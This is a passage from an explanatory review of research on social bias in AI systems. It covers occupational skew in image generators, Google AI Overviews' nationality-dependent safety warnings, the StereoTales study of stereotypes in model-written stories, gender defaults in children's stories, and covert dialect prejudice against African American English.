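Occupational tests of other commercial systems give widely varying results. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) tested Midjourney on 67 occupations without specifying a gender. Men appeared in 82.1% of images when the prompt named the job, but in 65.7% when it described the role. The test used one image per job for each style of prompt, so it can detect this overall difference but cannot measure the skew for any single job.

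*Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* used human raters, who disagreed about gender in only one of 1,200 images. Men made up 86.5% of the hospital executives in DALL-E's images, 69.5% in Midjourney's and 50.3% in Google Imagen's. White people made up 94.5%, 75.0% and 51.5%, respectively. Because people classified the images, DeepFace's errors cannot explain these differences between products.

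An image generator can portray men and women equally often and still misrepresent race. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared images from three generators with US census data, using 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames. They generated 100 images per prompt and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, label the apparent race. Imagen 4 Fast over-represented White people the most and produced the lightest and most uniform skin tones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo diverged furthest from the census overall but produced the most diverse skin tones.

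Bias can also be judged by how users perceive it. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, collected ratings of occupational images from five generators and found that established bias metrics only partly matched people's judgements.

### Do generators exaggerate their training data?

Gupta and Brown call the difference between their images and the workforce an "amplification gap", but they did not examine any training images. The difference has two parts:

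output − workforce = (output − corpus) + (corpus − workforce)

Only the difference between the generated images and the training images is amplification, and its size depends on which training images are counted. Women are 16% of American engineers but only about 10% of the engineers Stable Diffusion drew for Seshadri and colleagues, which is 6 percentage points lower. Women appear in 25% of all the training images of engineers, so by that count the training data raise their share by 9 points and the model lowers it by 15. Among the training images whose captions state no gender, about 10% show women, so by that count the training data account for the whole gap.

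To test how much this choice matters, Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 images for each combination of 62 occupations and four prompts, and compared them with samples of up to 500 training images per occupation. For each occupation, they calculated

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. A positive A means that the output is more lopsided than the data. With all captions counted, engineers score 40 − 25 = 15.

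They argue that most of this apparent amplification comes from comparing captions and prompts that differ in content. Almost 60% of the captions state a gender, while none of the prompts do. Job titles can also differ in meaning. "President" in a caption may refer to the head of a local business association, but the bare prompt usually produces a head of state. When they made the captions and prompts more alike in several ways, the average amplification fell.

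| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the job | 12.57 |
| Only captions that state no gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions used as the prompts, no gender stated | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 makes the model look better than it is, because most of those captions specify a gender, and the model's images match it 98% of the time. The 2.05 is a fairer measure of what the model does when the gender is left open. Even so, Seshadri and colleagues have good evidence that early versions of Stable Diffusion mostly reproduced the gender skew in comparable training images.

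Some amplification remained with both restrictions in place, averaging only 1.11 points for prompts that began "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 for those that began "A portrait photo of." The guidance scale may account for some of this, since stronger guidance can enlarge a skew. The averages leave out occupations whose majority gender differed between the training and generated images.

Other researchers have reported amplification using different comparisons between outputs and training data. Seshadri and colleagues note that Friedrich and colleagues selected training images by how well the pictures, rather than their captions, matched a prompt, and still found that Stable Diffusion amplified bias. AlDahoul and colleagues compared SDXL's images with 88,714 faces from LAION-5B. The faces were evenly divided between men and women, but 65% of SDXL's images for "a photo of a person" showed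 men.

This last comparison is weak because the researchers chose training images with captions containing words such as "woman" and "man", which their prompt did not contain. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also found more men than women in a different sample of LAION-5B. The racial skew was smaller in the generated images, where white people made up 47% of the faces, compared with 63% in the training sample.

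An experiment with a different kind of model, an image classifier, shows how training can amplify a bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a classifier trained on people's judgements of whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. People chose "sad" 53% of the time, and the classifier chose it 65% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the judgements with random labels, 53% of them "sad", the classifier chose "sad" every time. If the pictures give no information about the labels, always choosing the more common label produces the fewest errors. An image generator draws samples instead of always choosing the likeliest answer, so it can in principle preserve a 53% majority.

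Even if the mismatch explains much of the measured amplification, people who ask for an engineer still see proportionally fewer women than the corpus contains. As one remedy, Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the training captions to resemble real prompts.

### Do the images change what people believe?

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments, meaning they published their plan in advance. In the gender experiment, each participant saw six images of people in one job, such as accountants, and then estimated what percentage of Americans in that job are men. Some saw six men generated by SDXL, and others saw three men and three women generated by a version of SDXL adjusted for diversity. A separate group of 135 people gave estimates without seeing any images.

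The all-male images increased gender bias in the estimates, and the mixed images reduced it. Two other experiments found the same pattern in estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. In the experiment on race, mixed images reduced bias, but all-White images had no significant effect. Telling participants that an artist, not AI, had created the images made no significant difference.

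Participants answered immediately after seeing a deliberately one-sided or balanced set, and some may have taken the pictures as a hint. Glickman and Sharot used a less direct measure and showed people the generator's typical output. They asked Stable Diffusion for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. Their participants repeatedly looked at six real portraits of people of different races and genders and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.

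After participants saw the AI images, their choice of White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%, so repeating the task does not explain the rise. The experiment cannot show that the effect is specific to AI images, because ordinary photographs of mostly White male managers might do the same. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the change lasts.

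Generated faces can also affect how people judge real job applicants. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, measured attractiveness rather than who appears in which job. Human raters found the faces from all 23 generators with enough rated images more attractive than photographs of real people, although the prompts never mentioned looks. In a separate experiment, 570 Americans assessed applicants for a customer-service job. Depending on their group, they saw some profiles with real, retouched or AI-generated faces. Every group also saw the same twelve test candidates, all with real photographs.

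Participants who had seen AI faces advanced 72.5% of the test candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw only real, unretouched faces. They also rated the candidates as less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect. Alvero and colleagues had chosen AI faces that raters found especially attractive, so ordinary generated images may have a smaller effect. The AI faces averaged 5.75 for attractiveness on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.99 for the real faces. The AI and real faces also differed in polish and demographic make-up, so the cause of the lower ratings is uncertain.

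## Stereotypes in AI-written stories and in Google's search answers

Generated text also contains stereotypes, and in August 2026 many people saw them in Google's AI Overviews, the short answers that a language model writes and Google places above the ordinary search results. When users typed that they were alone with someone, the advice they got depended on that person's nationality.

Tangermann and Christian (2026) ran some of these searches for *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone*, an article on the news site Futurism. For "I'm alone with an African", Google advised users to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. A search about an Indian produced a similar warning. Drecksler (2026), in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*, reports that for a Brit, Google suggested offering tea and remarking on the weather.

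The contrast also appeared in French. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, quotes two answers from a video by the comedian Alicia C'est Tout. For an Italian, the advice was to enjoy the Italian charm but trust one's intuition if one felt unsafe. For an Algerian, the second sentence gave the numbers for calling the police and texting for help. Both answers mention safety, but it is more prominent in the one about the Algerian.

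Accounts differ on how the controversy began. Saliou traces it to the comedian's video, which Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) dates to 23 August. But Tangermann and Christian had published their article on 20 August, crediting a Reddit user with the discovery, and Euronews dates Google's first public reply to the same day. The video set off the controversy in France three days after the problem had become public in English.

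### Google's reply and the fix

Google replied on X that results for such searches "aren't what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It added that results vary a lot from search to search and that the "inconsistent warnings aren't unique to any one group", as quoted in Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*.

Both points have some support. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026) got a warning when the query named a Muslim but not when it named a Christian or a Hindu, while other users reported warnings for other religions. Mitra, who researches search engines, suggests that results differ by place, time and user, and that Google may sample its answers instead of always showing the most likely one. In Common Sense Media's *Google’s AI Search is failing kids*, testers asked one history question repeatedly and got materially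 different answers 43% of the time.

With this much variation, one pair of screenshots proves little. Suppose every nationality had the same 50% chance of drawing a warning. A comparison of one search about an Italian with one about an Algerian would show a difference half the time, and in half of those cases the warning would be about the Algerian. People share the striking pairs and not the others. But chance alone would favour no particular group, and in most of the reported contrasts the Western nationality gets the harmless answer. There were exceptions, such as a neutral answer about a Haitian cited by Euronews. A proper measurement would repeat each search perhaps a hundred times from the same place and compare how often the warning appears.

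Google quickly changed its answers to at least some of the searches. Drecksler, summarising Futurism's reporting, writes that answers about nationalities became neutral after Futurism contacted the company, though a search about someone from Virginia Beach still brought up the warning. The French video appeared three days after Google's reply, so either the fix had not yet reached French searches or the comedian had filmed the searches earlier.

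Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported on 2 October that answers in Russian still differed by ethnic group. A search about a Belarusian returned an answer about kindness and humour, while one about an Avar, from a people of the Caucasus, returned advice to find a crowded place or seek help. Answers about Uzbeks had switched from warnings to hospitality in late September. Life.ru is a tabloid with state funding and ran only a few searches, so its evidence is weak. If the results are accurate, Google's correction was reaching one group at a time. That would conflict with Google's *AI Overviews*, a 2024 post about earlier mistakes, which describes updates that cover broad sets of searches. Broad corrections also carry risks, as Google found with its Gemini image generator in 2024.

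### Training data, web pages or a safety rule?

According to Drecksler, Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. The warning about Virginia Beach fits this explanation, since a resort city is an unlikely target of ethnic prejudice. But all of these searches contained the word "alone", including those about Italians and Brits. The word may explain why a search engine showed emergency numbers at all, but something else must explain why it did so for only some nationalities.

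The web pages behind an answer could cause that difference. An AI Overview draws on pages that Google retrieves at the time of the search, and a search about an Italian might return holiday romances while one about an Algerian returns crime reports. In a separate case, Google blamed a website for an answer about race, according to the title of Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response*. In its 2024 post, Google mentioned new limits on jokes and on material written by users. Even so, when Common Sense Media checked 2,100 citations in Google's answers, 29% led to sites such as Reddit, Facebook and YouTube.

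Retrieved pages do seem to matter here. According to Islam Channel, the new answer about being alone with a Muslim described it as completely normal and safe, and also mentioned the uproar over AI Overviews. The model had probably received news reports about its own earlier answers. Anyone who repeats the search now retrieves that coverage too, which makes it hard to reproduce the original behaviour or to know how much of the improvement was Google's work.

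The main evidence for training data as the cause comes from tests of rival systems. Saliou tried similar French prompts on Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. All three, to varying degrees, favoured the Western nationalities in the test over several African ones, and all three presented *gitans*, a French word for Roma people, as dangerous from the outset. OpenAI and Anthropic train on much the same web as Google but do not share its safety flag, and Saliou attributes the result for *gitans* to widespread racism against Roma. However, both companies have their own safety rules, and chatbots can also search the web, so the test cannot separate the effect of training data from these other influences. According to Life.ru, Google acknowledges that language models can reproduce stereotypes from their training data, but this is a general warning, not an explanation of the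 August answers.

The three causes could also work together. Suppose a safety system shows emergency advice whenever a danger score passes 50. The word "alone" adds 40 points to every search. "Italian" adds 5 and "Algerian" adds 15, because the model has learned these associations from web text. Only the search about the Algerian passes the threshold. Google's explanation would then be correct, but the difference between nationalities would still come from the data. Google could test this by running the same searches with the flag switched off, and then again without the retrieved pages. Its reported statements do not explain why the warning appeared for some groups and not others.

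Whatever the cause, the harm is representational because the answers depicted whole nationalities as a threat. The bias is overt because the user names the group. The answers could also have practical effects if a nervous user followed the advice and called the police about someone who had done nothing.

### 650,000 short stories

Three months earlier, a far more systematic study had appeared, *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), which had 23 language models from 10 providers write stories of about 200 words. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and placed the character in a situation such as a job interview. The model had to invent everything else. Combining 79 such facts, grouped under 19 attributes, with 36 situations gave 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated the parts of the prompts by hand into ten languages,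 and each model wrote one story per prompt in each language, about 650,000 in all.

Three language models then read every story and extracted the character's attributes. If a prompt specified only a high income, for example, they recorded the gender, religion, job and so on that the story had added. The researchers looked for pairs that occurred together too often. Their measure was the lift:

Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

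Here P(b | a) is the share of stories with trait b among those whose prompt specified a, and P(b) is the share with trait b across all values of the same attribute. A pair counted as an association if its lift was at least 2 and was statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons.

The figures below are invented to show the calculation. In this example, gender has three values, and one model writes 360 stories for each value, covering 36 situations in ten languages.

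| Gender given in the prompt | Stories | Characters who work in the arts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 360 | 36 | 10% |
| Woman | 360 | 54 | 15% |
| Non-binary | 360 | 180 | 50% |
| All | 1,080 | 270 | 25% |

The lift for non-binary characters and the arts is 0.50 / 0.25 = 2, which just meets the threshold. Their share is more than three times the women's, but the lift is lower than that ratio because the overall share includes the non-binary characters. When an attribute has three equally common values, a group qualifies only if its share is at least twice the other two shares combined. This makes the threshold strict for attributes with few values, so the study probably misses many milder gender stereotypes.

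The direction of a pair matters for the same reason. Only three of the 23 models gave women administrative jobs often enough to qualify when the prompt specified the character's gender. When the prompt specified an administrative support job instead, models tended to make the character a woman in all ten languages.

Lift is measured here against the model's own stories, not the real population, so a high lift can reflect an ordinary fact, such as older characters being retired. Lift also does not measure how common a pairing is. A trait that rises from 1% of stories to 3% has a lift of 3 but is still rare.

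To identify which of the 1,580 associations were harmful, the researchers recruited 247 people in the UK. Each person rated 50 of these pairs on a five-point scale for whether the pair reinforces a harmful stereotype, so about eight people judged each pair. A pair counted as harmful if its median rating was 4 or more. Raters judged only the pairs, not the stories, so the ratings do not show whether any particular story was demeaning.

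By this standard, 15% of the associations were harmful. Each model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations, alongside about 200 harmless ones. All 23 models tended to place non-binary characters in the arts and creative industries. Twelve models exceeded the threshold for giving Jewish characters financial jobs, and ten exceeded it for making high-income characters Jewish. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models that users rated more highly produced slightly more harmful associations, though this link was weak.

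All the raters lived in the UK and 89.9% were White, so they may not have recognised stereotypes that are hurtful elsewhere. Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately chose a uniform panel, because raters from opposed cultures would have disagreed more, and they describe their counts as lower bounds. That is reasonable for stereotypes unfamiliar in Britain, but the panel may also have condemned some pairs that people in another country would consider harmless, so a different panel would not necessarily find more.

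### Where the shared stereotypes come from

A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, and some appeared in all. Le Jeune and colleagues infer that the models probably inherited them from shared pretraining data and similar post-training. They did not measure this, so their evidence is weaker than that of Girrbach and colleagues, who could compare models with the LAION-400M data.

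The overlap could also come partly from developers tuning their models on similar examples, including text that other companies' models wrote. The measurement could contribute too, because the same three models extracted the attributes from every story. If those three tended to label a wealthy banker as Jewish when the story didn't mention religion, the same false association would appear in the results for all 23 models that wrote stories. The researchers checked extractions by hand in English and French and found few invented details, so such errors probably explain little of the overlap in those two languages.

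Le Jeune and colleagues also suggest that each provider's choices about data and tuning affect how many harmful associations its models produce, but the evidence for this is weak. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral produced somewhat fewer than those from Google and Alibaba, though the differences between providers were not statistically conclusive.

In about half of the cases in which a model produced a harmful association, the association appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. This suggests that the models did not simply learn one set of prejudices from English text and apply it everywhere. English prompts led models to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. Models linked living in the countryside with illiteracy almost only in languages that they associate with developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch stories shared many harmful associations although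 Dutch is not a Romance language, which suggests that region matters more than language family. A few pairs, such as poverty with disability, appeared in all ten languages.

The groups targeted by stereotypes also varied by language. The researchers listed majority and minority groups for each language and compared the stories in that language with those in the others. Models generally produced fewer harmful associations about a language's own majority and more about its minorities. Christians were an exception, with more harmful associations in languages whose speakers are mostly Christian. Le Jeune and colleagues think the word "Christian" leads models to write about a particular kind of person, such as a working-class Latin American immigrant in the English stories, and to repeat stereotypes about that kind of person.

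This pattern fits the Google affair, in which the most discussed French example was about Algerians and the most discussed Russian example was about Avars. It also fits the idea that models learn local prejudices from local text, although the number of harmful associations did not clearly depend on how much training text a language has. A developer who tests only in English will miss many of these associations.

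Le Jeune and colleagues also tried three versions of the prompt on a set of stories. One gave no instruction about fairness, one encouraged diverse and inclusive characters, and one forbade stereotypical depictions. Forbidding stereotypes tended to reduce the harmful associations. Encouraging diversity made little difference, perhaps because a model can add characters from more groups and still give them stereotypical jobs and incomes.

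### Animals in children's stories

A model can also leave a group out while appearing neutral. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes a University of Washington study led by Melanie Walsh. The researchers had six models continue a story that opens with an animal announcing that it must go somewhere, such as a river or a shop. They collected 23,800 continuations across seven animals and four settings. The animal was gender-neutral or had no gender in 57% of them, male in 41%, and female in only 2%.

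Walsh had earlier examined 300 popular children's books. Most of the common animals in them were usually male, but cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. When 1,300 people completed similar stories, every animal was more likely to be male. Human writing is therefore an obvious source of the male default, but it doesn't explain why most of the animals in the AI stories were gender-neutral. Walsh hypothesizes that AI companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias when an animal's gender is unspecified. The researchers could not check this because most of the models are proprietary.

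Neutral wording alone does not explain why 41% of the animals in the study were male and 2% female, a ratio of about twenty to one. If a model would otherwise make 70% of the animals male and 30% female, and its developer then made 57% of each group neutral, about 30% would be male and 13% female. Either the original skew was much stronger than 70 to 30, or the neutral wording replaced female animals far more often than male ones. Temperature had little effect on the results overall, so random sampling is probably not the main cause.

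The models also differed widely. GPT-5.1 made 65% of the animals male, while Olmo 3, an open-source model, made 12% male and 85% neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most animals female, at only 4%. An audit that counted only how often a model uses "he" would rank Olmo as the fairest of the six, even though almost none of its animals are female.

### Why models pass bias tests and still write stereotypes

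Developers often measure bias with multiple-choice tests such as BBQ. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which one did something bad. If the text does not make this clear, the correct answer is that there is not enough information. Le Jeune and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, yet all 23 models in their study, including the most recent commercial ones, wrote harmful stereotypes.

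A BBQ question draws attention to the groups, and a model can avoid a stereotype by choosing the "unknown" answer. A model writing a story has no such option, because a character usually needs a job, a home and a family. The model fills in these details with whatever its training has made likely, and nothing in the prompt suggests that fairness is a concern.

The stereotype also cannot be detected from a single story, because the bias lies in how often the model writes about, for example, a wealthy Jewish banker, and one such story is fine on its own. Raters and filters usually check one answer or a few at a time, so developers can use them to train a model not to insult anyone and still miss the skew. To remove it, developers have to change how often each kind of character appears, since deleting bad stories would leave the skew in the acceptable ones.

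The researchers had the same 23 models rate how harmful the associations were, and the models' average ratings agreed moderately well with people's, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Compared with the human raters, the models underestimated the harm of stereotypes about income, education, employment, age and religion, and slightly overestimated it for gender. The differences were small, at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale for any attribute. But education, employment and income are also among the attributes with the most harmful associations in the stories, so a model checking its own writing would be most lenient about the stereotypes it produces most often.

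A high BBQ score is still useful because it shows that a model can avoid relying on a stereotype when a question presents one. But the questions name the groups they concern, so a high score doesn't rule out bias that a person's dialect alone can trigger.

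## How language models judge speakers of African American English

African American English (AAE) is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. A speaker may say "he be working" to mean that someone works regularly, or leave out "is", as in "he running". *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) puts the number of speakers at over 30 million. Speakers can be denied a home or a job because of their dialect. Earlier research found that American landlords in mostly White areas gave fewer appointments to callers whose voices sounded Black. Spelling and grammar alone are enough to trigger similar stereotypes in a language model.

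### Matched guise probing

Sociolinguists study this kind of prejudice with the matched guise technique, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the technique to language models in a method called matched guise probing. One of its AAE texts begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The standard American English version begins "I am so happy" and means the same thing. The researchers placed each version in a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. Neither prompt mentions race, so any difference in the probabilities must come from the dialect.

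The score for an adjective x is an average over all pairs of texts:

q(x) = average of log [ p(x | AAE text) / p(x | standard text) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE. Because the score is relative, "lazy" can have the highest score and still be an unlikely next word.

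The researchers used 2,019 AAE tweets paired with translations into standard English, and 2,000 unpaired tweets that differ in content as well as dialect. The unpaired tweets are more realistic, since people who write differently also tend to write about different things, but comparing them does not isolate the effect of dialect. The main results pool both sets. The 12 models were four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa and four of T5, all from about 2019, plus OpenAI's later GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

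### Stereotypes from the 1930s

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies in which Americans picked the traits they considered typical of ethnic groups. In 1933 their top choices for African Americans were "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid". Researchers repeated the exercise in 1951, 1969 and 2012, and the choices became more favourable over time.

GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated AAE most strongly with the same five words: "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". For these three models and GPT-3.5, agreement with the human choices was highest for the 1933 study and fell with each later one, almost to chance by 2012. Too few of GPT-4's probabilities were available to include it in this comparison.

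Prompts that named Black people directly produced much more positive words. GPT-4 associated Black people with "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", but writers of AAE with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. That comparison is imprecise because the people chose traits for a named group, while the models scored the writers of particular tweets. Asking people about the same tweets would be fairer. The contrast between the overt and covert words is more reliable because both come from the same models and scoring method.

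### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

Hofmann and colleagues next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models linked AAE most with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard and musician, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Jobs more strongly linked with AAE tended to have lower prestige in a US survey (R² = 0.193). The researchers report this trend for every model they could test, but in their supplementary results the R² for GPT-3.5 is only 0.020, which is not statistically significant. The test did not include GPT-4, so the evidence on prestige comes mainly from the older models.

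In two imaginary trials, the only evidence was an unrelated tweet by the defendant. In the first, the defendant was accused of an unspecified crime, and the model chose between "convicted" and "acquitted". In the second, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the model chose a sentence of "life" or "death". A fuller version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), breaks the results down by model. The table gives the overall percentages and those for four of the 12 models.

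| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, standard | Death, AAE | Death, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tested models | 68.7 | 62.1 | 27.7 | 22.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 55.8 | 56.0 | 45.7 | 35.6 |
| RoBERTa base | 82.1 | 77.7 | 24.6 | 28.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |

RoBERTa base and one version of T5 were exceptions to the averages and chose the death penalty more often for speakers of standard English. The conviction gap was larger in the newer GPT models, at 18 points for GPT-3.5 and 14.5 for GPT-4, compared with at most 6.3 for any version of GPT-2.

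Part of the gap in death sentences comes from what the tweets are about, since it shrinks from 4.9 percentage points to 3.0 when their meaning is held fixed. The gap in convictions, however, grows from 6.6 points to 8.5. No court decides cases this way, and Hofmann and colleagues oppose such uses. The trials show that dialect can change a model's decision when the model has no relevant evidence, but not how much dialect would matter alongside real evidence.

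### Did human feedback hide the prejudice?

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it, to see what post-training does. When African Americans were named directly, the associated adjectives changed from "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy" in GPT-3 to "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic" in GPT-3.5. The favourability of these overt adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. (The journal article prints the first number without its minus sign, but only the negative value fits the reported test statistic.) The favourability of the covert adjectives, those the models associated with speakers of African American English when race was not named, barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could explain.

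The abstract states that human feedback "exacerbates" the discrepancy between overt and covert stereotypes. The gap more than doubled, from about 0.9 points to 2.1, but only because the overt answers improved. The test provides no evidence that feedback made the covert stereotypes worse. It also compares only one pair of models, which may differ in ways other than the use of human feedback.

Larger models showed a similar split between overt and covert stereotypes. They predicted AAE text better than small models and had weaker overt stereotypes, but their covert stereotypes were stronger. A developer who tests only with prompts that name a racial group would see stereotypes weaken as models grow and would miss the stronger covert ones.

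### Is the prejudice specific to this dialect?

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 are biased against all dialects, or against anything that resembles bad English, rather than against African American English specifically. They measured stereotype strength, which is the average q for the 1933 stereotypes minus the average q for the other adjectives. A strength of 0.1 means the dialect raises the probability of the stereotypical words by about 10% relative to the other adjectives.

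| AAE text | Strength | Comparison text | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories rewritten in AAE | 0.029 | The same stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| Stories rewritten in AAE | 0.029 | The same stories in Indian English | 0.006 |
| "finna" (about to) | 0.070 | "fixin to", its Southern equivalent | 0.033 |
| AAE tweets | 0.097 | Standard tweets with random errors | 0.048 |

AAE affected the models' judgments of speakers more than errors did in every comparison. An invented error, "he am going", had no effect, while each of eight real features of AAE had one, the largest coming from the habitual "be". The models also predicted the error-ridden tweets far worse than the AAE tweets, so a failure to understand AAE does not explain the result.

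Still, random errors produced half the effect of real AAE. Hofmann and colleagues note that random deletions sometimes recreate features of the dialect, such as a missing "is", which may explain part of the effect. A general bias against nonstandard text probably contributes too. The test also measures only stereotypes about African Americans, so the low score for Indian English does not show that the models are free of prejudice against Indians. Models also judge writers of German dialects differently from writers of standard German.

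### Comparing two writers side by side

Real systems often compare people instead of rating each one alone, as when a hiring tool ranks applicants. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested both methods with the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a "mini" version of GPT-4 rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. All three models had gone through post-training.

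The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference between the two scores divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the standard tweets score 0.3 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, d is 0.5, a medium effect.

When the models rated the tweets separately, all three gave standard English better scores. The gap was widest for traits closely related to language. The effect size, d, was between about 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation, but below 0.2 for determination. Most gaps grew when the models compared the tweets side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, d rose by 52% on average, and Kondapally and colleagues call the effect large for every trait except determination. However, they set the threshold for "large" at 0.8 in one passage and 0.5 in another. In other versions of Llama, comparison did not consistently widen the gap.

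The prompts in these tests did not name the dialect. When Kondapally and colleagues named it in a side-by-side comparison, the gaps grew further for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. When the models rated tweets separately, naming the dialect slightly reduced bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama, so their abstract's claim that labels worsen the bias is too broad.

Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the 2024 study, in which overt stereotypes were milder than covert ones, but "overt" means different things in the two studies. Hofmann and colleagues named a race without showing any text, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and also showed the tweet. Both results could be right, because post-training may teach a model to speak well of Black people without teaching it to respect how some of them write.

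Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, refused more requests when the user claimed to be a Black man. When an instruction written in AAE hinted at the same identity, the models refused almost nothing, but their answers on sensitive topics were more negative. The dialect appeared in only one invented sentence, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the models may have reacted to its casual tone rather than to the dialect.

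### Attempts at a remedy

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it to give the AAE version of each tweet the same score it had given the standard version. When the model rated the tweets separately, fine-tuning narrowed the gap on about half the traits. When it rated the two versions side by side, fine-tuning narrowed the gap on four traits and widened it on the other eight.

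The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. Its introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the successes, while its results section reports larger gaps for both. Instructing the models to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the effect varied with the wording of the instruction and from run to run.

A different approach adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open models on 17,479 tweets. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The researchers averaged the difference between a model's internal activity on AAE and on standard text, then added part of that difference to the activity in four of the model's layers. This moved the models about twice as far toward matching the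 user's dialect as the best alternative method did.

A language model wrote the standard versions of these tweets, so some of the preference may be for machine-written prose. The fix also addresses only which dialect a model writes in, so a model could learn to answer in AAE and still associate AAE speakers with laziness.

### How the bias gets in

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) searched 12 open pretraining corpora for AAE, using a classifier that estimates which group's language a text most resembles. AAE's share of documents was highest in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, at 0.18%. It was 0.007% in the original RedPajama and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. Close to a tenth of the US population speaks AAE.

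The true shares are probably different, because the classifier makes many mistakes. Three native speakers checked 1,054 texts from C4, a widely used corpus. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a 50–60% probability of being AAE, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The classifier must also miss some AAE, but it would have to miss nearly all of it to make the dialect's share representative.

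Filtering removes some of the little African American English (AAE) in training data. C4's developers discarded every page containing a word from a block list. Judging by Deas and colleagues' counts for C4 with and without the list, this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled AAE. Most of the 16 automated filters they tested were also more likely to keep standard English than AAE, especially among song lyrics and social media posts.

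The AAE that remains in C4 can be a caricature of the dialect, and includes rap lyrics and posts by companies imitating it. The annotators judged more than a quarter of this text potentially inappropriate for a model to produce, but that figure is rough because they seldom agreed on which texts those were.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute the prejudice to the content of web text, such as posts that mock AAE. They argue that developers screen for open racism but not for the covert kind. The scarcity of AAE in training data could explain why a model handles the dialect poorly, but scarcity alone does not explain why the model associates it with laziness. The larger models in the 2024 study also understood AAE better while stereotyping it more. Pretraining is the most likely source of the stereotypes, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed them without any human feedback. The direct test, retraining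 a model on a corpus without the mocking text, is missing.

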